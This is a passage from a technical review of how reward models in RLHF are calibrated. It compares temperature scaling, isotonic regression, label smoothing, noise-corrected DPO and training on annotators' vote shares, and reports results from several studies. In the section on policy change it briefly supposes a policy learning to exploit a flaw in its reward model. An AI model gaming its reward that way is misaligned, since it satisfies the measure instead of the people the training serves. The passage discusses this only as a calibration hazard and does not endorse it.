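Since T is positive, dividing by it doesn't change the sign of any margin, so the ranking of responses and the model's accuracy stay the same. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark for language models that moderate content, reports that a single temperature cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but left the error rates and the order of items by confidence unchanged. Because the order doesn't change, no temperature could have improved the AUROC results in Zhang and colleagues' test of divided pairs. Dividing the rewards by T can still affect policy training, because it makes the penalty for drift stronger relative to the reward.

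### Distortions of different shapes

Temperature scaling corrects the distortion from majority labels well. Training on the majority of five labels roughly doubles the correct margin across a wide range of agreement rates, so a temperature of 2 recovers agreement rates between 60% and 90% to within about 2 percentage points.

Temperature scaling works less well when a reward model is trained with the required margins that Meta used for Llama 2. With a required margin of 3, a temperature of 3.9 gives the right prediction where the agreement rate is 70%, but it predicts 64% where the rate is 60% and 79% where the rate is 90%.

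Isotonic regression could correct all three. It replaces the logistic curve with a step function that never decreases as the margin grows. Suppose we sort the held-out pairs into four equal groups, from the smallest margins to the largest, and people choose the higher-scoring response in 55%, 64%, 60% and 78% of the pairs. The third rate is lower than the second, so the method merges those two groups and gives both 62%. If we enter every pair in both orders, the win probabilities of the two responses add up to 100%.

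This flexibility requires more data. *Detection and Mitigation of Algorithmic Bias via Predictive Rate Parity* (2022) generally favors a logistic fit when data are scarce, although this fails if the true relationship isn't logistic. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), a guide to correcting the confidence of models that choose between fixed options, warns that isotonic regression has no built-in protection against very small samples.

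### Margins and single scores

Platt scaling fits two numbers, a slope a and an intercept b:

win probability = σ(a × margin + b)

With b = 0, this is temperature scaling with T = 1/a. A pairwise forecast normally needs no intercept b because swapping the responses must change the probability from p to 1 − p. If b were 0.5, the formula would give A a 62% chance against an equally scored B, but also give B a 62% chance if we listed B first.

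An intercept b makes sense if people tend to favour the response they see first. The margin should then be the first response's score minus the second's, so that b measures the effect of position. Setting b to 0 after the fit gives a forecast without that effect.

Fitting b fails if the data always list the chosen response first, because increasing b then always lowers the loss and the predictions approach 100%. A temperature fit avoids this problem because its log loss depends only on which response people chose.

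*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) describes a different use of Platt scaling, which is to convert the score of a single response into the probability that the response is good. This requires labels for individual responses, such as whether each answer is correct, and an intercept, because the zero point of reward scores is arbitrary.

Even with an intercept, one fit may not suit every prompt. Pairwise training doesn't make scores comparable between prompts, so answers that score 3 might be mostly correct for one question and mostly wrong for another. Margins avoid this problem because they are differences between scores for the same prompt.

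### Agreed and divided pairs with the same margin

On the held-out pairs with a margin of 2, people chose the higher-scoring response 75% of the time. That average could arise if people split 95 to 5 on half of these pairs and 55 to 45 on the rest.

| | Agreed pairs | Divided pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 95% | 55% |
| Win probability at T = 1 | 88% | 88% |
| Win probability at T = 1.82 | 75% | 75% |

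The temperature reduces ECE from 0.13 to zero. But the average distance between the win probability and the agreement rate is 20 percentage points before and after, and the win probability for the agreed pairs becomes less accurate. The average squared error falls from 0.057 to 0.040 only because the overall average win probability is now right.

If annotators agree on one pair and disagree on another, but both pairs have a margin of 2, temperature scaling gives them the same probability whatever the value of T. Isotonic regression can't separate them either, because its only input is also the margin. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often give divided pairs margins about as large as those of agreed pairs, so this limit matters in practice.

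### Results on human votes

Few researchers have reported a reward model's calibration on human votes both before and after fitting a temperature. Thies and colleagues measured reward models without fitting a temperature and left correction methods to future work.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, fitted a separate temperature to each of their small reward models using 11,026 held-out pairs, then tested the models on 11,535 others. They report only the results after fitting, and their data include labels from a language model. Their plain Bradley–Terry models had an average log loss of 0.514 and an accuracy of 73.6%. Giving every predicted winner a 73.6% chance would yield a log loss of 0.577, so the size of the margins helped predict how often the models were right.

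*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026), a study of language models used as judges, is a closer match. Eight judges each rated about 25,000 pairs of responses from Chatbot Arena on six criteria, using a scale of 1 to 10. Kargi and Salinas averaged the differences in ratings and used the result like a reward margin. They fitted each judge's temperature to users' votes, leaving out ties.

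For one judge, Qwen3-32B, temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.14 to 0.03. The best temperatures for the eight judges ranged from about 1.7 to 2.8. After fitting, seven had an ECE below 0.06, but the eighth remained overconfident by about 10 percentage points.

These results show that a single temperature can bring predictions much closer to individual human votes. They are weaker evidence of how much a reward model would benefit, because a one-point difference on a ten-point rating scale doesn't correspond to any particular probability, whereas Bradley–Terry training ties a margin of 1 to a specific one.

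The best temperature also depended on how ties were treated, rising by a factor of about 1.8 when Kargi and Salinas counted each tie as half a vote for each response. A developer therefore has to decide whether the win probability should describe all comparisons or only those where people have a preference.

### WildReward's fit to designated answers

*WildReward* trains reward models on users' replies to a chatbot. A language model rates these replies from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction), and the reward is the expected rating. Differences between these rewards are not Bradley–Terry margins. The model was right on 87% of the test pairs with a difference above 0.2, which were about half of all pairs, but the logistic function would convert a difference of 0.2 to a probability of only 55%.

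The researchers therefore fitted a slope and an intercept on half of RM-Bench Normal, the benchmark's middle difficulty level. On the other half, ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, an existing reward model. The paper gives no ECE before fitting, so it doesn't show how much the fit helped. It defines the margin as the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's, which would make every label a win. When fitting the curve, the researchers presumably subtracted the predicted loser's score from the predicted winner's instead.

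RM-Bench's labels identify the designated better response to chat, mathematics, coding and safety prompts, which for a sensitive request may be a refusal. The 8-billion-parameter WildReward model matched these labels 78.4% of the time, but matched users' votes in PPE only 62.5% of the time. If its margins are about as large on both datasets, probabilities calibrated to RM-Bench would overstate users' agreement with the model by about 16 percentage points.

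### Separate temperatures for different domains

If the agreed pairs in the table were all about code and the divided pairs all came from requests for advice, separate temperatures of 0.68 for code and 10 for advice would fix both forecasts. The ranking of responses to any one prompt would stay the same, because they all belong to the same domain. But a domain that contained both agreed and divided pairs would still have the original problem.

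Each temperature needs its own comparisons. With 100 votes on pairs where the true rate is 75%, the observed rate has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. If every margin is 2, the correct temperature is 1.82, but an observed rate one standard error too high or too low would give an estimate of about 1.5 or 2.3. With 2,500 votes, the estimates would be roughly 1.75 and 1.9.

Kargi and Salinas compared a shared temperature with separate ones for 13 languages. They measured how closely the judges' Elo ratings of chatbots matched ratings based on human votes. For ten languages, the choice changed the average error by no more than 5 Elo points. For Czech, which had only 217 prompts, a separate temperature increased the error from 81 to 103 points. For Portuguese, it reduced the error by 9 points, which the researchers consider within sampling variation. They recommend the shared temperature.

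A developer could also let the temperature vary continuously with features of the prompt. *PACT* (2026), a study of models that choose between fixed options, tried this with 226 calibration examples. ECE fell on new examples in all nine runs, on average from 10.8% to 7.9% for the main training method. But the temperature depended on the prompt differently in each run, and the researchers concluded that most of the improvement probably came from the temperature's overall level. They call a single temperature a reasonable default.

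### When the policy changes

Suppose that when a developer fits the temperature, people prefer the higher-scoring response in 75% of pairs with a margin of 2. Later, the policy learns to exploit a flaw in the reward model, and that share falls to 60%. The right temperature for these pairs is now 4.9, but the old one still gives a probability of 75%. Roitman warns that changes in the distribution of scores during policy training can invalidate an earlier fit.

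If most people prefer the lower-scoring response, no temperature can make the reward model predict that preference. In the test by Zhu and colleagues, for example, a higher temperature would have reduced the Skywork reward model's overestimate of Gemma, but the model would still have given the same response the higher probability on every prompt.

Even when the policy doesn't change, a temperature fitted on one dataset can worsen calibration on another. *ufakzeka-karar* (2026), a Turkish model that chooses between fixed options, became less well calibrated on new questions when its developers applied a temperature fitted on validation data. In one training run, the calibration error rose from 0.027 to 0.045. The developers think the model was mildly overconfident on the validation questions but not on the new ones.

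Some fitted temperatures transfer well to new data. For five of Kargi and Salinas's judges, temperatures fitted on one Arena dataset worked almost as well as newly fitted temperatures on a newer Arena dataset and a French-language dataset. But two Qwen judges, which Kargi and Salinas left out of this transfer test, needed temperatures above 7 on the French data, compared with 2 or less on the original data. None of these tests involved a policy trained to score well with the judge.

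Roitman recommends collecting 50 to 200 new labels and refitting when a model's calibration drifts. With 50 labels, an observed rate near 75% has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, which is low enough to detect a fall to 50% but too high to measure a small change.

### A different scale for each training pair

Hong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Preference Scaling for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, change the scale of individual pairs during training instead of afterwards. Their loss for a pair is

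loss = −τ log σ(Δ/τ) + ρτ

The algorithm sets τ for each pair, between a lower and an upper bound. The developer chooses ρ, which controls how readily τ grows.

The researchers prove that the best margin for a pair is τ × logit(q), where q is the agreement rate. The best τ is the lower bound when people are divided and the upper bound when they mostly agree. The table uses the bounds from the paper's illustration, 0.1 and 5, and sets ρ = −0.5, so the best τ switches from the lower bound to the upper at an agreement rate of about 80%.

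| Agreement rate | Bradley–Terry margin | Margin with adaptive scaling | Win probability implied by the adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.08 | 52% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 11.0 | 99.998% |

The method therefore exaggerates the difference between close and clear preferences, and its margins no longer give calibrated win probabilities. Hong and colleagues say that τ is not meant for calibration. τ also works in the opposite direction from an ordinary temperature, since clearer preferences get larger values. The developer discards it after training.

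τ also doesn't provide independent evidence of disagreement. The algorithm recalculates it from the pair's current margin, and setting the loss's derivative with respect to τ to zero shows that the best value is proportional to the size of that margin, unless it reaches a bound. A divided pair with a large margin therefore gets a large τ. Keeping τ for forecasting wouldn't help, because with ρ = −0.5, σ(Δ/τ) would give the higher-scoring response a probability of about 80% in every pair whose τ is between the bounds.

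The reported benefits are in policy performance, and none of the experiments measured calibration. On three simulated robot tasks, with preference labels computed from the true reward, the best policies scored 6%, 9% and 28% higher than with the ordinary loss, while the reward models' accuracy was about the same. The method also has an adaptive version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On summarisation and dialogue tasks, adaptive DPO won more often against the starting model than ordinary DPO did, as judged by the language model Claude 2.

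Later methods also adjust the loss for each pair. APLOT, for example, sets a required margin using the similarity of the two responses and the difference between their rewards. Lin and colleagues included APLOT in their comparison and gave each model its own temperature. The APLOT models trained on hard labels then had a log loss of 0.529 and an accuracy of 72.6%, both slightly worse than the plain Bradley–Terry models' 0.514 and 73.6%.

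## What does label smoothing do to reward margins?

Label smoothing replaces every hard label with the same slightly less certain value, such as 90% for the chosen response and 10% for the rejected one. This limits reward margins during training, whereas temperature scaling rescales them afterwards. Smoothing makes a model trained on individual votes underconfident, but it can partly offset the overconfidence that comes from majority labels or from memorising the training data.

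### The smoothed loss

Let ε be the smoothing rate and Δ the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The loss for a pair becomes

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) − ε log σ(−Δ)

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss with a slightly reduced weight. The second is the loss for the opposite label, with weight ε. The slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − (1 − ε), so if every label on a pair agrees, the best win probability is 1 − ε and the best margin is

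Δ = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

The smoothed loss is lowest at a margin of about 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 4.6 for ε = 0.01. Without smoothing, a larger margin always lowers the loss. Raising the margin from 2.2 to 4 lowers the ordinary loss from 0.11 to 0.02, but with ε = 0.1 it raises the smoothed loss from 0.33 to 0.42.

When each response gets a single score, the model can't always give every pair its best margin. Suppose everyone prefers A to B, B to C, and A to C. The best margin for each pair alone is 2.2, but if A scores 2.2 above B and B scores 2.2 above C, then A scores 4.4 above C. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the total loss is lowest when A scores about 1.6 above B and B scores about 1.6 above C. The model then gives a probability of 84% to A over B and to B over C, and 96% to A over C. Training sets built from rankings of several responses, such as InstructGPT's, contain many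 such triples. On new pairs, margins can also exceed 2.2.

### Individual votes and majority labels

If a share p of the votes on a pair favours A, A's average smoothed label is p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε. The best win probability is therefore

(1 − 2ε)p + ε

With ε = 0.1, a true rate of 70% becomes 66%. The table compares this with the effect on majority labels.

| Agreement rate | Individual votes, smoothed | Majority of three | Majority of three, smoothed |
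|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 65% | 62% |
| 70% | 66% | 78% | 73% |
| 80% | 74% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 82% | 97% | 88% |
| 100% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

For majorities of three, smoothing brings the predictions within 3 percentage points of the agreement rate, except where people are nearly unanimous. It works less well for majorities of five, where it lowers the prediction at a 70% agreement rate only from 84% to 77%. A larger ε would correct this overconfidence but make the model underconfident at a 90% agreement rate. The temperature of 2 described earlier fits better because it rescales the margin, whereas smoothing multiplies the probability's distance from 50% by a constant factor.

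When a reward model is trained on individual votes, label smoothing with ε = 0.1 has the same effect as replacing a random 20% of the votes with coin flips. If annotators already answer at random 20% of the time, smoothing adds the same distortion again. A response that careful judges would prefer 90% of the time gets 82% of the votes, and smoothing lowers the model's prediction to 76%.

These figures assume that the model averages over many similar pairs. If a network memorises individual labels instead, smoothing limits real overconfidence. The model in the earlier example predicted 90% but was right on only 70% of new pairs. Smoothing with ε = 0.1 would lower its predictions to 82%, and ε = 0.25 would lower them to the correct 70%. But a developer needs held-out votes to find the right ε, and could use those votes to fit a temperature instead, without retraining the model.

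### Smoothing and noise correction

Researchers also use the smoothed loss when they suspect some labels are wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, trace its use in direct preference optimisation (DPO) to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell, who called the method conservative DPO. They argue that the smoothed loss biases what the model learns, and propose a different loss.

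In their noise model, people first choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and then each choice has a probability ε, below one half, of entering the data reversed. If 70% of choices favour A and 10% of labels are reversed, the recorded share for A is 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66%. The noise-corrected loss is

loss = [−(1 − ε) log σ(Δ) + ε log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2ε)

Label smoothing adds the loss for the opposite label, while this formula subtracts it. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, averaged over the random reversals, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss on the original choices. If s is the recorded share, the win probability that minimizes the corrected loss is (s − ε) / (1 − 2ε), which turns 66% back into 70% when ε = 0.1. Both methods are meant to make training robust to wrong labels, but they move the probabilities in opposite directions.

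| Recorded share (ε = 0.1) | Prediction with smoothing | Prediction with noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58% | 63% |
| 66% | 63% | 70% |
| 82% | 76% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% | 100% |

The corrected loss is suited to predicting people's considered preferences, provided the votes contain random slips at a known rate. The ordinary loss is enough to predict the votes of new annotators who make the same slips, because it already fits the recorded 66%. Smoothing is useful when the labels are more extreme than the agreement rate, as majority verdicts are, or when the network would otherwise memorise them.

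Noise correction makes memorisation worse. With ε = 0.1, it amounts to training with a label of 1.125 for the chosen response and −0.125 for the rejected one. No win probability can reach 1.125, so if all the labels on a pair agree, the loss keeps falling without limit as the margin grows. The ordinary loss flattens out, which slows the margin's growth. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid the problem in their guarantees by assuming that the model's parameters and outputs are bounded.

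A third option is to include the reversals in the prediction itself and train the model with

loss = −log[(1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ)]

Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers has this form, with ε = 0.05. When the recorded share is 66%, the loss has its minimum at 70%, as the corrected loss does, but it never falls below zero. Chowdhury and colleagues nevertheless reject it as biased because its average over reversals differs from the ordinary loss on the original choices. They also show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on it. That bound is a poor guide to calibration, since minimising the smoothed loss gives 63% instead of 70%.

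Both noise-aware losses depend on knowing ε. If no votes are reversed, correcting for a 10% reversal rate turns a true 70% preference into 75%. Single votes aren't enough to estimate ε, because a recorded 66% could be the true preference or a 70% preference with 10% of votes reversed. Repeat judgments could help. The 68% repeat rate described earlier would imply ε = 0.2 if every mismatch came from a random slip. Noise also increases the amount of data needed. By Chowdhury and colleagues' bound, the corrected method needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons when 10% of labels are reversed as when none are, and 25 times as many when 40% are.

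The two methods are easy to confuse in software because they can share a setting. In an earlier version of Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, which covers a library for training language models on preferences, "label_smoothing" sets the noise rate for both conservative and robust DPO. If a developer sets it to 0.1 and 70% of the recorded votes favour A, the implied win probability for A that minimises the loss is 66% with conservative DPO and 75% with robust DPO.

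### Tests of policies and reward models

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the losses on a task where they knew the noise rate. GPT-2 large, a small language model, had to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They labelled 10,000 training pairs with the classifier's choices and reversed 40% of the labels at random. They then trained a reward model with each loss and optimised a policy against it, and also trained policies directly with DPO.

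| Training loss | Average true reward with a reward model | Average true reward with DPO, after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no labels reversed | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Smoothed | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Noise-corrected | 0.94 | 0.99 |

Noise correction did best on the noisy labels both with a reward model and with DPO, while smoothing helped only with a reward model. The DPO result varied during training, and after 400 steps the smoothed version was ahead by 0.82 to 0.72. The paper reports spreads across generated reviews, not across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

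The experiment measured policy performance, not whether the win probabilities were calibrated. It also closely matched the corrected loss's assumptions. The classifier always preferred the same response in a pair, and the researchers had removed pairs with nearly equal rewards, so all the disagreement in the labels came from the reversals they introduced. With human votes, the same correction could remove real disagreement.

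On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where the noise rate is unknown, the researchers tried four values of ε with the corrected loss and chose 0.1. With GPT-4 as the judge, corrected DPO improved Llama 2 7B's win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2% over the starting model, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO and 39.2% for smoothed DPO. They also used ε = 0.1 for smoothing, so the comparison favours noise correction if smoothing works better with a different value.

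*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) suggests why conservative DPO can produce worse policies. Conservative DPO's training signal for a pair disappears once the implied win probability matches the label, even if the policy still often chooses poor responses. In a simulated problem with 100 possible actions, rewards trained with the conservative loss fitted the preferences accurately, but the policy's most likely action was a low-reward one that was common in the data. This isn't evidence against calibrated rewards, because the simulation combined rewards with the frequency of each action in a fixed proportion, and giving the same rewards more weight would also have moved the policy towards better actions.

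Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied smoothing directly to reward models. They trained ten models based on Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data and averaged the models' margins for each training pair. For about a quarter of the pairs, the average favoured the response the annotator had rejected. They then sorted the pairs by this average, split them into tenths, trained new reward models on the separate tenths, and tested those models on held-out pairs.

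- On the tenth where the models disagreed most strongly with the labels, smoothing reduced the harm from labels that were probably wrong.
- On a tenth with averages near zero, it had almost no effect.
- On the tenth with the strongest preferences, the ordinary training loss quickly fell to almost zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Smoothing prevented the collapse in training loss and clearly improved performance.

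The results near zero fit the formula above, which leaves a rate of 50% unchanged. The results on the strongest preferences are what we would expect if smoothing mainly limits memorisation. Wang and colleagues report performance curves but no measure of calibration.

During ordinary training, most win probabilities were close to 0 or 1 by about 10,000 steps, or two passes over the data, on held-out pairs as well as training pairs. A calibrated model with such probabilities would almost always predict the annotator's choice, which is implausible here because Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons. Reversing the most suspect tenth of the labels made the probabilities reach the extremes sooner, at about 5,000 steps, so cleaner labels may improve a model's ranking while making its overconfidence worse.

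Wang and colleagues also combined smoothing with a required margin equal to the ten models' average margin for each pair, which worked especially well on the strongest preferences. If they applied the required margin inside the logistic function, as Meta did for Llama 2, it is added to the limit that smoothing sets. For one pair, a request for a singer's home address, the average was 9.16. With ε = 0.1, the best margin would be about 11.4 instead of 2.2, so the combination no longer keeps win probabilities near 90%.

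### Can smoothing replace real vote shares?

A uniform ε treats every label as equally doubtful. *RE-PO*, a method for training on unreliable preferences, criticises the assumption that all labels are equally reliable, since annotators differ in expertise and effort. Pairs also differ in how much annotators agree on them, yet smoothing gives the same 90% label to a response that everyone prefers and to one that won by a single vote.

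Two studies from 2026 compared label smoothing with real vote shares, though both trained classifiers rather than reward models. Kohli used the ChaosNLI sentence pairs, which have 100 votes each. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories, in *Same Target, Different Basins*.

In the table below, excess log loss (KL divergence) is the model's log loss minus that of a perfect forecast of the vote shares. The correlation is between the spread of the model's probabilities and the spread of people's votes, so it is high when the model is less certain where people disagree.

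| Training labels | ChaosNLI: excess log loss | ChaosNLI: correlation | CIFAR-10H: excess log loss | CIFAR-10H: correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.226 | 0.49 | 0.575 | 0.29 |
| Smoothed majority | 0.175 at best | 0.45–0.49 | 0.473 | 0.21 |
| Vote shares | 0.136 | 0.64 | 0.356 | 0.39 |

In both studies, smoothing reduced excess log loss about half as much as vote shares did. It did not make the models better at identifying which items people disagree on, and it made them worse at this on the photographs.

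Kohli tried five levels of smoothing, which gave the majority answer between 97% and 67% of the label. At the 80% level, excess log loss was 0.177 on each third of the items (clearest, middle and most divided). Training on vote shares gave 0.121, 0.121 and 0.167. The heaviest smoothing did better than vote shares on the most divided third, at 0.143, but worse on the clearest third, at 0.265. Even with a temperature fitted afterwards, the best smoothed model had an excess log loss of 0.161 and a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.127 and 0.65 for vote shares.

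Kohli first tested the vote-share model against the same annotators whose votes it had learned from, which may have given it an unfair advantage. Kohli therefore trained models on 80 annotators' votes and tested them against the other 20. The correlation was 0.58 for the vote-share model and at most 0.42 for the models trained with label smoothing.

With just three votes per training item, excess log loss was 0.154 and the correlation was 0.57, both better than at any level of smoothing. Kohli used all 100 votes on the validation items to choose when to stop training, so a project with only three votes on every item might gain less.

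Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also replaced each photograph's votes with those for another photograph chosen at random. Accuracy fell to 12%, barely above chance. This shows that labels must belong to the right items, but it is weak evidence about the value of knowing which items are ambiguous, because the shuffling also gave most photographs the wrong category.

Reward models may benefit less from vote shares than these classifiers did. A classifier can spread its probability over several answers to one ambiguous item, but a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement about a pair only by bringing the two scores closer together. Changing either score also changes the margin between that response and every other response to the prompt.

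## Does training on annotators' vote shares help?

Training a reward model on vote shares usually makes its win probabilities less extreme than training on majority labels does, and this tends to improve their average fit to human votes. Temperature scaling might achieve much of the same improvement. There is little evidence that training on vote shares helps the model predict which pairs people disagree on.

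### The soft-label loss

If a share v of a pair's annotators prefer A, and Δ is A's score minus B's, the soft-label loss is

loss = −v log σ(Δ) − (1 − v) log σ(−Δ)

Label smoothing uses a loss of the same form but gives every pair the same label, whereas the vote share v comes from the votes on that pair. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin Δ is σ(Δ) − v, so the loss is lowest when the win probability σ(Δ) equals v. If three of four annotators prefer A, the loss is lowest at a margin of 1.1, which gives A a 75% win probability. With a majority label, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew.

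Unanimous pairs still have no finite best margin. If 90% of a population prefer A, four annotators will unanimously choose A 66% of the time, making the vote share v equal to 1. Soft labels therefore reduce the pressure towards extreme margins but don't remove it.

Now suppose a developer enters each vote as a separate training example instead. If k of m annotators chose A, the losses add up to

−k log σ(Δ) − (m − k) log σ(−Δ)

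This is m times the soft-label loss with v = k/m, so its slope is m times as large and the best margin is the same.

The two methods can still differ in practice. A pair with five separate votes counts for more than a pair with three, unless the developer divides each pair's loss by its number of votes. The developer must also decide how to count ties, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry example must have a winner. If two annotators choose A and two call a tie, counting ties as half votes gives A 75%, but dropping them gives A 100%. Separate votes on a pair can also fall in different training steps, so the model trains on the same text several times in each pass over the data.

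The models that Zhang and colleagues trained on all the votes were thus nearly soft-label models. They were less confident than the models trained on majority labels, but no better at identifying the most divided pairs. This suggests that soft labels can lower a model's confidence without helping it identify disagreement. The loss moves each training pair's win probability towards its vote share, but on a new pair the model has to predict disagreement from the text and represent it through two scores. Zhang and colleagues had only about 10,000 pairs per dataset, so more data might help.

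The equivalence also means that soft labels have the same target as single votes, with less noise, while majority labels change the target.

Other losses can use vote shares too. Halpern and colleagues use the squared error (σ(Δ) − v)², which is also smallest when σ(Δ) equals the vote share v, but it corrects confident mistakes more slowly than the soft-label loss. If a model gives response A a 98% chance of being preferred on a pair that divides people evenly, the slope with respect to Δ is 0.48 for the soft-label loss but only 0.02 for the squared error.

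*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* uses the vote share as a weight instead of a target. Its method for training policies directly has, in terms of the implied reward margin, the loss

loss = −log σ((2v − 1)Δ)

where v is the share for the more popular response. An evenly split pair has no effect on training. With a 75% share the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, as it does with a hard label, only more slowly. The researchers consider it wasteful to update a policy just to balance two equally good responses. For calibration those updates are useful, because they shrink a margin that is too large for a divided pair.

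### Vote shares against majority labels

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* contains the most direct comparison for reward models. The researchers trained Bradley–Terry models from Llama 3 models of three sizes, once on soft labels and once on majority labels for the same pairs. They tested the models on the human votes in PPE and on RewardBench's designated answers. The table shows Brier scores, where lower is better and a constant prediction of 50% scores 0.25.

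| Training data | Parameters | Human votes: soft labels | Human votes: majority labels | RewardBench: soft labels | RewardBench: majority labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1 billion | 0.248 | 0.288 | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| MultiPref | 3 billion | 0.236 | 0.295 | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | 8 billion | 0.234 | 0.275 | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1 billion | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0.204 | 0.198 |
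| HelpSteer2 | 8 billion | 0.248 | 0.235 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1 billion | 0.276 | 0.291 | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| HelpSteer3 | 3 billion | 0.267 | 0.285 | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| PersonalLLM | 1 billion | 0.262 | 0.310 | 0.239 | 0.270 |

On human votes, soft labels did better than majority labels in six of these eight comparisons. They made almost no difference for the smaller HelpSteer2 model and made the larger one worse. Five of the soft-label models beat a constant prediction of 50%, compared with only two of the majority-label models.

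Most of the improvement probably comes from smaller margins. The researchers found that soft labels shrank the margins, while accuracy on the human votes never differed by more than about 2 percentage points between soft-label and majority-label training. Temperature scaling could also have shrunk the margins, but the paper does not include it as a baseline. For the 3-billion-parameter MultiPref model, soft labels lowered the Brier score from 0.295 to 0.236. A very high temperature would move all of the majority-label model's predictions to roughly 50% and lower its score to 0.25, so the best temperature for these votes would remove at least 0.045 of the 0.059 difference.

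The ranking reverses on RewardBench, where the model trained on soft labels scores 0.209 and the one trained on majority labels scores 0.194. The two tests can rank models differently because a model calibrated to human votes can look underconfident when scored against designated answers. If 70% of people prefer the designated answer, a model that gives it a 70% probability has an expected Brier score of 0.21 on human votes and 0.09 on the designated answer. A model that gives it 90% scores 0.25 on human votes and 0.01 on the designated answer.

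Here, though, a difference in accuracy could explain the reversal by itself. The majority-label model ranked 75.9% of RewardBench pairs correctly, and the soft-label model ranked 71.7% correctly. If each model had used its overall accuracy as the probability for every predicted winner, their Brier scores would have been 0.183 and 0.203, a slightly larger gap than the actual one.

The reversal did not recur with the other MultiPref models. With 8 billion parameters, the soft-label model was more accurate on RewardBench and had a better Brier score. With 1 billion, it ranked only 44.7% of the pairs correctly, worse than guessing, but still had the better Brier score because its probabilities were less extreme. The paper does not report how much these results vary between training runs, so chance may explain some of the changes in which model did better.

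The soft labels in this experiment were also somewhat too extreme, because the researchers discarded every pair whose votes were evenly split. Suppose 60% of the population prefer A to B, and four annotators each vote for one or the other. A's vote share averages 60% across all possible outcomes, but 65% once two-two splits are discarded. Similarly, a 70% preference for A becomes 77%. Keeping the even splits would have removed this distortion.

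Neither test has several votes per pair, and the people who voted in PPE are not the annotators who supplied the training labels. The results therefore show less overconfidence on average, but they don't show that the models are better at identifying pairs on which annotators disagree. The paper's proposed model, which predicts a mean and a variance for each response, did better than both kinds of Bradley–Terry model in most of these tests.

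### Turning "slightly better" into a number

A soft label can also come from a single annotator. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) derives one from the annotator's graded answer. On a five-level scale, "better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, "same" 0.5, "slightly worse" 0.25 and "worse" 0. These numbers replace v in the soft-label loss.

The method assumes that the labels are unbiased, meaning that their average over randomly drawn annotators equals the pair's agreement rate. Individual annotators can be far off if their errors cancel. Liu and colleagues compare this to a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which 787 guesses of an ox's weight averaged 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

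Ordinary ratings of preference strength can violate the assumption that the average label equals the share of people who prefer response A. If everyone finds A slightly better, the average label is 0.75, but 100% of people prefer A. If 60% strongly prefer A and 40% slightly prefer B, the average is 0.7, but only 60% prefer A. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. Annotators would then be predicting other people's preferences rather than stating their own, and those who overestimate how many people share their view would bias the labels.

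The researchers say their assumption is no stricter than the usual one for binary labels, and with two levels the assumptions are identical. But a random person's vote for their own preferred response is automatically unbiased, while a graded label also requires the numbers to mean what the developer thinks they mean.

If the assumption holds, finer scales reduce noise. Suppose 80% of people prefer A. A binary vote is 1 with probability 80% and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.16. On a scale of 0, 0.5 and 1, annotators could answer 0.5 ("same") 40% of the time and 1 ("better") 60% of the time. The average is still 0.8, but the variance is 0.06, so one such label is about as precise as the average of nearly three binary votes.

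Liu and colleagues state this advantage in terms of Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a family of models can fit random noise. Lower complexity gives a stronger guarantee that a model's loss on its training pairs will be close to its loss on new pairs. They prove that the complexity with any unbiased graded scale is no higher than with binary labels, and no lower than if annotators could report the agreement rate exactly. Their theorem does not give the size of the benefit.

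The researchers used a large Skywork reward model to simulate the population. They converted its margins into probabilities, treated these as the true agreement rates, and generated unbiased labels from them. They then trained two small models on each kind of label, with five runs per setting. Their five-level scale used 0.2 and 0.8 for slight preferences.

| Labels | Llama 1B: RewardBench accuracy | Llama 1B: log loss | Gemma 2B: RewardBench accuracy | Gemma 2B: log loss |
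|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7% | 0.574 | 82.4% | 0.571 |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 0.572 | 85.8% | 0.570 |
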